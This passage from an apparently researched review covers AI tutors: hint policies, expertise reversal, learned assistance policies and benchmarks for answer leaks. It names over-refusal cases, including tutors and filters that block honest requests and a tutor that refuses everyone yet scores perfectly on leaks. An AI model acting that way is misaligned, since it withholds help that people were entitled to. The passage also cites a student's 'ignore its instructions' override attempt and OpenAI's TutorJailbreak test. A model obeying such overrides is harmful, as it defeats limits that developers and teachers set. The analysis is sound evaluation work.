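A more selective policy has done better. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) describes a logic tutor with a predictor, HelpNeed, trained on earlier students' work. Before each step of a proof, HelpNeed predicts whether the student is likely to be unproductive, and the tutor shows an unrequested hint only if so. Among students who completed the tutor, the 66 who had this version later wrote shorter proofs in less time on a post-test without hints than the 45 who had an ordinary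 version. Both groups could also ask for hints while using the tutor. A follow-up, *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022), added each student's use of hints to the predictor to try to miss fewer students who needed help.

These results are compatible because Razzaq and Heffernan replaced hints on request with automatic hints after every error, while the logic tutor kept hints on request and added others where it predicted the student would struggle. A chat tutor can copy the second arrangement by answering requests, responding to a first mistake with only "check that line", and offering a hint unasked when the student repeats a mistake or the student's estimated skill is low. The evidence comes from logic proofs, where the program had many earlier solutions to learn from, so a tutor for essays or open-ended projects couldn't count on equally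 good predictions.

### Students who misuse hints

Students also click through hints to reach the answer. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, cites 2006 work by Aleven and colleagues in which 30% of students' actions were rapid requests for one hint after another, without enough time to read them. An earlier paper by Aleven's group classed 72% of all actions as unproductive help-seeking, which also includes guessing and avoiding help. Under a later version of the group's model, 17% of actions counted as errors. The figures evidently depend a great deal on which actions the researchers count as unproductive.

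Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, studied a related pattern they call gaming the system, in which students get correct answers by exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help. Of all the off-task behavior they observed, gaming had by far the strongest association with reduced learning, and its frequency correlated with post-test scores as strongly as prior knowledge did. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that 10–40% of students game the system at least sometimes.

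The contingent rule is easy to game because failure brings more help. A student can type "idk" three times and get a worked example. The same trick would raise a limit on help based on knowledge tracing, because each wrong answer lowers the estimate of what the student knows. A tutor should count a failure only when the student has tried something new, such as a different line of algebra or an explanation of what they did. It should also not treat a short or clumsy attempt as cheating, since a confused student may have little to write.

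Roll and colleagues tried to teach students to use hints better. Their Help Tutor ran alongside the Geometry Cognitive Tutor and compared each of the student's actions with a model of good help-seeking. If a student skipped through hints or kept guessing, it showed a message recommending a different action. The second of two classroom studies added a lesson on seeking help and exercises in which students judged their own knowledge.

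With the Help Tutor, students made fewer help-seeking errors, asked for the bottom-out hint less often and spent longer reading hints. In the month after the second study, with the Help Tutor switched off, they still read a hint for 12 seconds before asking for another, compared with 8 seconds in the ordinary group. But they learned no more geometry in either study, and they used the hints printed in a paper test no better than other students.

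Roll and colleagues suggest that motivation may explain both the misuse and the poor learning. A student who doesn't care about geometry will skip through hints and learn little, and a 12-second wait won't make that student interested. They also note that their model measured how long students spent on a hint but not what they did with it. This is a reason for a chat tutor to ask students to use each hint, such as by applying it to the next line, before giving another. A delay or a warning about overuse is easier to build, but the Help Tutor's results suggest that it is unlikely to improve learning.

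### Examples first or failure first

All these rules wait for the student to try something. Two bodies of research disagree about whether a beginner should have to.

Research on worked examples suggests that beginners should see a solution first. Someone who doesn't know a method has to search for it, which leaves less attention for understanding. As students learn more, examples help less and can even hinder them by repeating what they already know. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named this the expertise reversal effect. In 2001, they found that examples helped inexperienced trade apprentices, but after more training the apprentices learned more from solving problems.

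Research on productive failure, a term from the learning scientist Manu Kapur, supports the opposite order, in which students attempt a problem before they learn how to solve it. For example, they might try to invent a measure of how consistent a footballer is. They usually fail, and then a teacher explains the standard method and compares it with their attempts. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur found an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations for attempting problems before instruction.

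The two camps disagree less than their names suggest. In productive failure, every student eventually gets a full explanation, so it doesn't support a tutor that lets a student fail and then asks another question. The studies also tend to measure different things. The benefit of failing first appears mainly in conceptual understanding and in applying an idea to new situations, while worked-example experiments often test problems like the ones students have practised. The tasks differ too, since a student can use common sense to invent several rough measures of consistency, each of which makes part of the standard formula easier to appreciate, but it's hard to see what a student would invent in place of the rule for expanding brackets.

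To settle whether an explanation should come before or after an attempt, researchers would need to vary the order while keeping the explanation and total time the same. They would need students with different levels of prior knowledge, tasks that do and don't allow partial solutions, and tests of both procedure and concepts. Until then, it makes sense to keep an example as the default for an unfamiliar procedure, and to start with an attempt when the student already has some relevant ideas.

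Other experiments show that results depend heavily on exactly what help the tutor gives or withholds. McLaren's *The Assistance Dilemma and Discovery Learning* compared three levels of help for 87 college students in a virtual chemistry laboratory. One group had almost no help, one could ask for hints and got feedback when badly off track, and one had to follow prescribed steps. The groups did about equally well on problems like the ones they had practised, but the middle group did best on conceptual questions, especially its stronger students. A student in the prescribed group compared the experience to "communist chemistry", while one with almost no help wrote, "It makes me feel really stupid."

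*To Tutor or Not to Tutor*, an earlier experiment by Razzaq and Heffernan, offers only weak evidence against expertise reversal. Eighth-grade students who got a problem wrong either read a full solution or worked through it in guided steps. Each condition lasted 20 minutes. Stronger students appeared to learn more from solutions, and weaker ones slightly more from guided steps, but the interaction wasn't statistically significant overall (p = 0.17). The paper reports a significant result on one hard question, but the test statistic printed beside it is far too small to match.

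The pattern would make sense if it held up. A strong student who has made a mistake may need only a glance at the solution before moving on. In the symbolization topic, students who read solutions got through about 17 problems, compared with 12 for students who worked through guided steps. A weaker student may not manage to study a solution unless someone asks about each part. "Less help" can therefore mean less information or less supervision, and students may need different amounts of each.

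The timing of feedback is similarly complicated in the Cognitive Tutor experiments that Koedinger and Aleven reviewed in 2007. Immediate correction in the LISP tutor saved time, even for strong university students. But Santosh Mathan and Koedinger found that students studying spreadsheet formulas learned more when the program gave them a chance to notice a mistake before it helped. Finding errors is part of using a spreadsheet, so a tutor that catches every error immediately removes some of the practice students need. In the equation exercise, a tutor could give the student the same chance by asking them to put x = 7 back into the original equation before it mentions the bracket.

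### Learning the rule from data

A developer can have a program learn from students' results when to give more or less help, rather than writing the rule by hand. Min Chi, Kurt VanLehn, Diane Litman and Pamela Jordan did this in 2011 with Cordillera, a physics tutor that converses in ordinary language. At many points in a problem, Cordillera could either ask the student for the next step or state it. The researchers first collected data from 64 students for whom Cordillera made these choices at random. They then used reinforcement learning to find which choice tended to lead to higher learning gains in each kind of situation, described by features such as the student's recent performance and the difficulty of the step.

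The first policy did no better than random choices. For the second, the researchers based the reward on the size of each student's learning gain instead of a simple split between high and low gains, and gave the program many more features to choose from. Students who used this version learned more than the earlier groups, although every group covered the same physics problems. Small decisions about asking and telling can therefore affect how much students learn, and a learning algorithm can find better ones, but only if the developer gives it a suitable reward and a good enough description of the student.

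The groups were small, with 37 students on the first policy and 29 on the second, and they used the tutor at different times. Random choice is also a weak baseline. Still, the experiment based the reward on tests that people took, which is rare in later work. This was feasible because Cordillera had only two options at each point, both written by human authors. A language model can write almost any reply, and a few dozen students can't provide enough results to compare them all.

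### Whether language models adapt

A language model doesn't need a hand-written table of situations. It can read the whole conversation, so it might adjust its help without an explicit estimate of what the student knows. Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou tested this in 2025 using 75 situations from a real tutoring system. They gave three models a full description of each situation, then removed one part at a time, such as the student's errors or the skills involved. If a model was using that information, removing it should have changed the reply.

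The replies changed much less than they should have. Only one of the three models, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, showed a statistically significant response to the student's errors. GPT-4o followed instructions reliably but was often too direct. All three models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. The method also measures only whether the wording changed, so it can't show whether the change suited the student. The test is still useful because a fluent reply can look personal even when the model would have written much the same thing to anyone.

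Few tutoring studies estimate what the learner knows, use the estimate to decide what the tutor does, and then measure the result. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, only 20 explicitly estimated the learner's knowledge. In most of these (14), the estimate changed what the tutor did, but only nine also had an explicit teaching policy and measured a later outcome for the learner or the task.

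This estimate is harder to make from a conversation. Knowledge tracing needs a list of right and wrong answers, each tied to one skill, but a student in a chat may write "ok so the 3 goes with both?" A language model can label such messages by skill and correctness, and Adak and colleagues describe several systems that do this. They warn that if the list of skills is wrong or too coarse, the estimates will be consistent but misleading. For example, a single skill called "solving equations" would mix up the bracket mistake on turn 1 with the mistake about collecting terms on turn 5.

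A model may also drift over a long conversation. Adak and colleagues cite work in which tutors moved away from the level they were told to teach at. Training can also make a tutor stop fading its help. It is therefore safer to keep the estimate and the help ceiling in ordinary program code and pass the ceiling to the model on each turn. The most encouraging result in the survey comes from a five-month high school trial that divided the work in a similar way. A separate reinforcement-learning system chose each student's next problem while a language model did the tutoring. These students scored higher on an unaided final exam than students who had the same tutor with a fixed sequence of problems.

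That trial supports adapting the choice of problems, which is also what Cognitive Tutors use knowledge tracing for. It doesn't show that adapting the level of each hint helps. Before running a trial of that, a developer can do a quicker check by sending the tutor the same message, "I got 3x − 2 and I'm stuck", once with a record of five correct expansions in a row and once with a record of five failures. If the tutor gives the same hint both times, it isn't using the record.

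## Deciding who gets staged help, who gets the answer and when to decline

Rules for raising and lowering the level of help assume that the person asking is a student who ought to do the work. That is usually true for a tutor on a course website, but a general assistant may get the same equation from a pupil, a parent checking homework or an engineer who only needs the result. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this uncertainty as one reason for writing detailed rules for its models, since an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation".

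### Withholding an answer and refusing harmful content

Assistants refuse to answer some questions, such as how to make a nerve agent, because the content is dangerous whoever receives it. A tutor withholds a solution like x = 9 even though it is harmless, and the same model should give it to an engineer immediately. Pisan calls the tutor's task "refusal-under-knowledge". The tutor must stay warm and helpful while withholding the answer from a frustrated student who can see that the tutor has it and asks for it outright.

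A ban on help with nerve agents has to hold for every user, while a limit on homework help applies to a particular exercise and can be lifted by the person who set it. Instructors using Pisan's tutor, for example, can switch on full solutions. Mistakes with homework also do much less harm. A student who gets a leaked solution loses the practice from one exercise, so a tutor can lean towards helping in doubtful cases, whereas a model should lean towards refusing when a request might involve a weapon. Asking for the answer isn't a sign of bad intent either, and Pisan's tutor never tightens its limits just because a student bluntly demands the solution.

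OpenAI has moved towards partial help even on dangerous topics. Its earlier safety training taught models to judge the request, then either comply fully or refuse. This works badly when innocent and malicious questions look the same, as when someone asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI described a method, used for GPT-5, that judges the reply instead. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

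$$r = h \times s$$

In a made-up example, full ignition instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so their reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.2. General safety advice that sends the user to the manufacturer's manual scores 0.6 and 1, so its reward is 0.6. Training therefore favours the most useful reply that stays safe.

Safe completion, like graduated help, replaces a flat refusal with part of what the user wanted. But if a developer reused the formula for a tutor, with $s$ measuring whether the reply avoids a leak, the tutor would reveal as much as it could without leaking. A student who needed only a question about the bracket would get the whole expansion, because a rater would find that more helpful. In graduated help, the best reply is the least revealing one that lets this particular student continue. The aims also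 differ, since a teacher wants the student to end up with x = 9, whereas OpenAI never wants the user to end up with the dangerous details.

### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules outrank instructions from the developer who built the application, and the developer's instructions outrank the user's. Guidelines rank lowest, and context is enough to override them.

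In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer has told the model that the user is a ninth-grade algebra student who should get hints instead of the answer. The student has to find the sides of a garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. The student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem step by step. In the approved reply, the model agrees to work through the problem together and asks the student how to turn the description into an equation. OpenAI counts a reply that just starts solving the problem as a violation.

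The model withholds the answer here because a developer told it to. Without such an instruction, OpenAI wants the model to assume good intentions and refuse only if a higher-ranking rule requires it. A student who pastes the garden problem into an ordinary chat can therefore expect a solution.

OpenAI also trains models to respect this ranking. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes rewarding a version of GPT-5 mini for following a higher-ranking instruction when a later message tried to override it. When the rule came from the developer, the model's score on an internal test called TutorJailbreak rose from 0.97 to 0.99.

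Telling a model not to give away the answer may achieve little, as OpenAI's own example shows. A student asks for the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0, and the developer has given the tutor this instruction. In the reply that OpenAI presents as correct, the model factors the equation into (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and asks what value of x makes this zero. If the lesson is about factoring, this reply gives away the step the student was meant to practice and leaves only x + 1 = 0 to solve. A model can obey "don't give the answer" and still do nearly all the student's work, so a developer who wants staged help needs to set a limit on how much help the model gives.

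Students who want tutoring in ChatGPT can turn on study mode, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. According to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025), the mode asks guiding questions suited to the student's goal and skill level. It uses custom system instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers, scientists and education experts. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains that students can turn the mode off by deleting the Study icon from the message box, and that it isn't available in Temporary Chats, Projects or GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT).

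At first parents couldn't keep a child in study mode, as BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* pointed out. In July 2026 OpenAI gave parents with linked accounts a setting that turns study mode on by default in a teenager's new chats. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, in which it automatically enrols users it believes are under 18. But Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* notes that many of the features most relevant to learning still require a parent to link accounts and change the settings.

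*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, deals more directly with dependence. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. Under this approach, Claude would usually give the answer unless one of those exceptions applied.

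Askell and colleagues also let companies that build on Claude make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, which would cover a school's limit on homework help. But they don't want Claude to do a watered-down version of a task while implying that it's doing its best. A tutor that follows this rule may give just a hint, as long as it is open about holding something back.

Claude and Gemini each have a mode for staged help that users have to select. Anthropic introduced Claude's learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to all users that August. In this mode, Claude asks students how they would approach a problem before explaining it. Also in August 2025, Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini app. It breaks a problem into steps and uses questions, diagrams and quizzes, and it draws on LearnLM, Google's project to train models to follow teaching instructions.

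All three companies therefore answer by default and tutor when someone asks for it. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), five instructors argued that when students ask for an essay or the solution to a programming quiz, assistants should respond with questions by default, without waiting for them to choose a study mode. But quizzes are hard to recognise, since a student's request for a function that tests whether a number is prime looks just like a programmer's.

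### Matching the reply to the evidence

The assistant should choose its response based on what it can find out about the user's purpose. Age is a poor guide, because plenty of adults are learning algebra and a teenager may need a number for a budget.

| Situation | Evidence the assistant has | Reply that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Student on a course tool | The exercise, the teacher's rules and often a record of earlier work | Staged help up to the ceiling, even if the student asks for the answer |
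| Student on a general chatbot | Study mode, a mention of a class, or an attempt with a mistake in it | Staged help, with the full solution if the student clearly asks for it |
| Adult who only wants the result | A work task, or a remark such as "I just need the number" | The answer, with enough working to check it |
| Live exam | The exam's status on a course tool, but usually only the user's word on a chatbot | No help with the question, and an offer to go through it afterwards |
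| Unclear request | A bare equation or a pasted question | The answer with short working, or a first step with the rest on offer |

A user's own attempt at a problem is some of the best evidence that they want staged help. Someone who only wants the value of x has little reason to type out 3x − 2 = 12 + x and ask where it went wrong, so the assistant can point to the first line and wait for the user to correct it. When the user sends only an equation to solve, the assistant has much less evidence of what kind of help they want.

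A simple calculation helps with the unclear cases. Let $p$ be the probability that the user is trying to learn, $L$ what a learner loses if the assistant gives the answer, and $C$ what anyone else loses if it gives a hint instead. Staged help is the better choice when

$$pL > (1-p)C$$

If an unwanted hint does half as much harm as a lost chance to practise, the assistant should give the hint whenever $p$ is above one third. Both harms are hard to measure, but a developer can reduce $C$, the harm of an unwanted hint, by having the assistant offer the full solution alongside it. If the assistant says "Start by multiplying out the bracket. Do you want to try that, or shall I show you the whole solution?", the engineer can get the solution with one short message. This also works better than asking "Is this homework?", which gives a student in a hurry a reason to lie.

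The assistant shouldn't ask such a question every time. OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial clarifying questions and, when the user's intent is unclear, to give a sound answer or a safe guess if they can, stating their assumptions. If a user sends a bare equation with no sign that they are a student, a reasonable guess is that they want the answer and three lines of working. If their next message is "oh, I forgot to multiply the 2", that shows they are studying, and the assistant can leave more of the next exercise to them.

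#### Live exams

A tutor has the clearest reason to decline during an exam, when help that would have been useful the day before gives one student an unfair advantage. A course tool can check whether an exam is running. Pisan's tutor gives almost no help on any topic the student is being examined on, even if the instructor has turned on full solutions.

A general chatbot has no such record, and a photograph of a live exam paper looks the same as a photograph of last year's. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that several Chinese companies, including Tencent and Moonshot, dealt with this by disabling photo recognition in their chatbots during the hours of the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. The companies didn't need to guess who was cheating, but every honest user lost the feature too. This was feasible only because the whole country takes the exam on the same days.

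For ordinary exams, a chatbot that refused anything resembling an exam question would mostly deny help to people who were revising. A chatbot should decline when users say they are sitting an exam that bans outside help. Otherwise, the people running the exam have to supervise it.

### The case against withholding

Withholding a harmless answer that someone has asked for is paternalistic, because the assistant's developer or the teacher overrides that person's judgment about what they need. It also slows down people with good reasons for asking, and may achieve nothing if they can get the answer from another tool.

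Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave students in a large university programming course a chatbot that explained concepts but wouldn't write code. After starting a chat, students could press "See Solution" to get a full answer. Of the 885 students who took part, half pressed it on at least one of three short exercises, and 14% pressed it on all three. Very few students in the survey described earlier had asked for direct answers, so students' stated preferences are a poor guide to their behavior.

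Many students pressed the button because they were stuck, and some of them worked backwards from the solution to understand it. Others wanted to check finished work, were short of time or were curious about what the model would write. Many of those who didn't use the button said they would learn more by solving the problem themselves, and some felt that using it would be cheating, although the course allowed it. One student asked not to be given "the option to be lazy".

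Students who used the button on all three exercises averaged 66 on the course's supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never used it. Students who used it once averaged 72 and those who used it twice averaged 73, about the same as students who never used it. Kapoor and colleagues note that students who were already struggling may have needed the solutions more. The experiment can't show whether the button harmed anyone's learning.

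The setup also made the button unusually attractive. Unlike the solution feature, the restricted chatbot didn't receive the text of the exercise, so students had to explain the problem before it could help. In the first exercise, the instructions told students to ask the chatbot for the code, which it wouldn't provide. The three exercises together were worth 0.1% of the course grade. Half is therefore a rough indication of demand, which might have been lower with a better tutor.

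Some of the same researchers then varied how the tutor helped. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in an introductory Python course to a chatbot that only asked questions or one that gave brief, direct explanations. Neither gave complete solutions. In each group, half the chatbots also received the exercise and the student's code. The analysis covered 132 students.

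| Chatbot | Received the exercise and code? | Rating for help in completing the tasks (out of 5) | Students who fully explained a bug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct explanations | Yes | 4.27 | 67% |
| Direct explanations | No | 4.16 | 61% |
| Questions only | Yes | 3.53 | 48% |
| Questions only | No | 4.12 | 50% |

The differences in ratings were statistically significant, but the differences in explaining the bug were not. Students disliked the chatbot that asked questions most when it had all the information it needed to help, and one called it "super rigid".

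Seven of the 30 students with that version (23%) also used another chatbot, compared with 9–15% in the other groups. This difference could also be due to chance. Across all four groups, 20 students used another chatbot, and 17 complained that the assigned chatbot's guidance was inadequate. These figures may be too low, because Eastwood and colleagues excluded students who never used the assigned chatbot, including any who went straight to another one.

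Both kinds of chatbot withheld the solution, but students gave high ratings to the one that explained things and objected to the one that answered every question with another question. Graduated help moves on to an explanation or an example when a question doesn't help, so these results are much stronger evidence against question-only tutoring than against staged help.

An earlier classroom study also suggests that students will use a tutor that doesn't write their code. In 2024, Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues reported on CodeAid, a programming assistant they ran in a class of 700 students for a 12-week semester. CodeAid answered conceptual questions, outlined programs in pseudocode and marked mistakes in students' code, but it didn't give them finished code. Students used it about 8,000 times. Pisan takes the study as evidence that this approach is practical and that students want more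 directness than is good for them. The study can't establish the second claim, because it examined usage and opinions and didn't test whether more direct help would have reduced learning.

The charge of paternalism is strongest against a general assistant that decides to teach an adult who hasn't asked to be taught. OpenAI says it makes as many of its instructions as possible easy to override, partly to avoid paternalism. The charge is much weaker when a student has chosen study mode or a teacher has set an exercise as practice. The student who didn't want the option to be lazy was asking for a limit, and such a limit can pass Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection.

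Because students complain about delay, the tutor should give them a way to reach the solution. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a tutor could unlock it for students who have been stuck for a long time. An instructor in *Relying on LLMs* proposed that the assistant start by saying that it will guide the student's thinking, explaining why, and promising to give the correct solution at the end. This promise makes a series of hints easier to accept. Some students will still wait for the solution without trying, so the tutor should ask for a real attempt before giving the solution.

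No tutor can stop students from leaving. Pisan accepts this and tries to make the restricted tutor the easiest option, partly by revising replies that give too much help instead of blocking them. Over-blocking drives away students who were willing to work. By the earlier calculation, withholding the answer doesn't help a student who would respond to a hint by opening another chatbot.

A teacher can also reduce what students gain by copying. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a restricted chatbot in a university course of about fifteen students. The chatbot was excellent for students willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". The course therefore lets students use AI on their projects but ends with a one-on-one conversation in which each student must explain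 and defend the work.

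## Measuring leaks, excessive help and refusals

Once a developer has decided who should get staged help, the next step is to write the tests, before training anything. Tests written after training tend to make the existing tutor look better than it is. Running the tests on the untrained model also gives a baseline for each training method, and may show that a better prompt is enough.

| Measure | What it counts | Who or what scores it |
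|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | Dialogues in which the tutor gives away the solution or leaves only trivial work | An LLM judge that has the reference solution |
| Ceiling compliance | Replies at or below the highest rung allowed on that turn | An LLM judge assigns the rung, and a program compares it with the ceiling |
| Over-help rate | Replies that reveal more than the ceiling allows or the student needs | The same program for the ceiling, and teachers or a judge for the student's needs |
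| Over-blocking rate | Honest requests that the tutor refuses, or answers with less help than it should | Teachers write down the help each request deserves, and a judge compares the replies |
| Solve-rate gain | The student's rate of correct answers after the dialogue minus the rate before | A program checks the answers |

A tutor can stay within the ceiling and still give too much help. For example, if the ceiling is a worked example (H5) but the student needs only a question about the bracket (H3), giving the worked example reveals too much. A tutor that refuses to help also stays within any ceiling.

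Leak rates depend on the unit. If a tutor leaks in 2% of its replies, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a dialogue with ten replies is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{10} \approx 0.18$$

One leak can spoil an exercise, so the dialogue is the better unit.

Measuring the gain in solve rate requires repeated attempts, because a simulated student may solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each test problem before the dialogue and 16 after. If 4 attempts succeed before and 10 after, the gain is 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375. When the gain was positive, they normalised it by dividing by the largest gain possible. In this example, that is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the normalised gain is 0.5.

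The student's gain is a poor indicator of how the tutor achieved it. In these tests, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters gave away the solution in 93% of dialogues, yet the simulated student still had a normalised gain of 0.14 on a new problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in only 5% of dialogues, and the gain was only a little higher, at 0.21.

### Why leak rate alone picks the wrong tutor

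Suppose a developer tests three tutors, giving each 100 honest requests for help and 100 demands for the answer. Tutor A leaks 2 answers, both in response to demands, and refuses 40 honest requests. Tutor B leaks 8 answers and refuses 3 honest requests. Tutor C leaks no answers because it refuses every request.

| Tutor | Leak rate on demands | Over-blocking rate on honest requests | Total mistakes |
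|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 42 |
| B | 8% | 3% | 11 |
| Refuses everyone | 0% | 100% | 100 |

A scores better than B on leak rate alone, but so does a tutor that refuses everyone, which gets a perfect score. Choosing A over B prevents 6 leaks but adds 37 refusals, so A is better only if a leak does more than six times as much harm as a refusal. That weighting is hard to defend for homework, where a leak does little harm and a refusal may drive a willing student away. The comparison also depends on the share of requests that are honest. If leaks and refusals are equally harmful, A is better only when that share is below about 14%.

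The test is also too small to show that A leaks less. With 100 demands per tutor, the difference between 2 leaks and 8 could be chance (p is about 0.10), and reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about 200 demands per tutor. The difference between 40 refusals and 3 is too large to be chance.

Some tutors score well on leak measures by doing little. Macina and colleagues measured a leak rate of 17% for an untrained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, but 70% of its turns reached the student empty and so couldn't leak anything. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, tested a strict filter that replaced suspect replies with stock ones. Before filtering, at least two of three LLM judges saw a leak in 181 of 599 replies. That number fell to zero after filtering, but the filter had replaced 581 of the replies, and the judges rated the results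 as less helpful.

The honest requests should include some that look like demands for the answer. If a student who has solved the equation asks "Is it 9?", the tutor should say yes, and if a student says "just tell me what a coefficient is", it should give a definition. Without such cases, a tutor can pass the test even if it annoys students by treating every direct question as an attempt to get the answer.

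### Where a leak begins

Two developers can report very different leak rates for the same replies. Here are five possible replies to the student who wrote 3x − 2 = 12 + x:

| Reply | What it reveals | Leak rate if this row and those above it count |
|---|---|---|
| "x = 9." | The final answer | 20% |
| "You get 2x = 18, so what is x?" | Everything except trivial work | 40% |
| "The left side should be 3x − 6." | The key step | 60% |
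| "You forgot to multiply the −2 by 3." | The error | 80% |
| "What does the 3 multiply?" | Where to look | Not a leak |

Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, count only the first row as a leak. Their annotators recorded whether the tutor revealed a final answer, right or wrong, so "You get 2x = 18" passes and a mistaken "x = 7" fails. Macina and colleagues also count replies that make the remaining work trivial. Kadir includes any decisive calculation, and any hint that narrows the search so much that the student no longer works out the key step, unless the teacher has authorised it. Pisan's rule against naming the exact bug covers the fourth row, though Pisan classes that as over-help.

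A low leak rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer defines what counts as a leak. Developers can report a separate rate for each threshold, which also shows where a tutor's help tends to stop. A program can find most final answers by searching for the number, but recognising the key step requires judging the reply against what the exercise is meant to teach.

### What the benchmarks score

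Published benchmarks each save part of this work. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) has seven tasks. Two test mathematical skill, and three test whether the model understands a student's work, for instance whether it can find the first wrong step. In the other two, the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a student, with a simple prompt in one task and detailed teaching instructions in the other. The conversations come from MathDial, in which human teachers taught simulated students, and Bridge, in which experts rewrote the replies of novice online tutors.

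Many different replies could be good, so a program can't grade them against a single reference answer. The researchers instead trained a small reward model (1.5 billion parameters) on pairs of replies. The better reply in each pair met more teaching criteria, such as asking a guiding question, and replies that contained parts of the solution ranked lower. On 482 test examples, the reward model scored the expert's reply higher than the novice's 84% of the time. Prompted LLM judges did so less than 70% of the time, even when their prompts spelled out the criteria, and reward models for ordinary chat did only slightly better than guessing.

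A tutor's score is how often the reward model rates its reply above the human teacher's. In 2025, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics solved 88% of the problems but won only 6% of these comparisons. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but smaller gap in mathematics up to eighth grade, where leading models did very well on tasks with checkable solutions but struggled to apply teaching principles.

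Newer general models usually beat the teachers on this measure. Macina and colleagues reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro won 75% of comparisons on MathDial and Gemini 3.6 Flash won 78%. But the Qwen2.5 model that leaked in 93% of full dialogues also won 60%, so a good score on single replies is weak evidence of how a model will behave over a whole conversation.

The reward model also gives higher scores to hints and questions regardless of what the student needs, as do other benchmarks. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) combines the criteria of four benchmarks into one score, which falls if the tutor states the result of the next step, or answers a question and stops. But a student who asks what a coefficient is may need only a direct answer.

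#### Matching the help to the moment

TutorMoments, introduced in *When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues, 2026), tests whether help suits the situation. The researchers collected 462 transcripts of human tutoring sessions, almost all in mathematics, with students in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers read 122 of them and picked out 1,536 moments where the tutor made, or should have made, an important choice. Several teachers then described each situation, what the tutor did and how well it worked.

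The benchmark uses 520 of these moments. Half call for support, and half call for more challenge, such as asking a student to explain a correct answer. The AI tutor takes over from the human and writes three replies, with a simulated student responding in between. An LLM judge then classifies what the tutor did. A tutor gets credit for appropriate support or challenge only if it doesn't also do too much of the student's thinking. The researchers call that mistake over-scaffolding, and it counts here as over-help.

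In the table, the first figure is for a prompt that simply asks for good tutoring, and the second is for a prompt that explains the trade-off that the benchmark scores.

| Tutor | Appropriate support | Appropriate challenge | Moments without over-help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62%, 86% | 21%, 83% | 46%, 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73%, 90% | 22%, 71% | 55%, 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72%, 89% | 16%, 65% | 60%, 82% |
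| GPT-5.5 | 27%, 77% | 5%, 53% | 17%, 67% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

With a plain prompt, every model often over-helped and rarely challenged students who were ready for a challenge. The second prompt made a large difference, so the models' defaults account for much of the problem. The human figures are not a fair standard, because the teachers were partly looking for moments that the tutors had handled badly.

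These scores also depend on the rest of the set-up. When Macina and colleagues ran 100 moments with a different simulated student and a different judge, Claude Opus 4.8 with a plain prompt scored 83% for support, 48% for challenge and 67% for avoiding over-help, all at least 20 points higher than in the original test. A developer should compare tutors only within one set-up, and rerun the test for newer models instead of relying on published scores.

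TutorMoments starts at points where teachers thought the tutor had a decision to make. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), a model instead monitors a simulated student's work and decides whether, when and how to step in. This setup can detect a tutor that interrupts students who were doing fine.

#### Marking replies to mistakes

Maurya and colleagues list eight things to check when a tutor replies to a student's mistake. Five concern teaching: whether the tutor recognises the mistake, locates it, reveals the answer, gives correct guidance and makes the next action clear. The other three are coherence, tone and whether the reply sounds human. Their benchmark, MRBench, contains 1,596 replies from seven language models and from human tutors. In a pilot, four annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators had postgraduate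 degrees in computer science but didn't need to have teaching experience.

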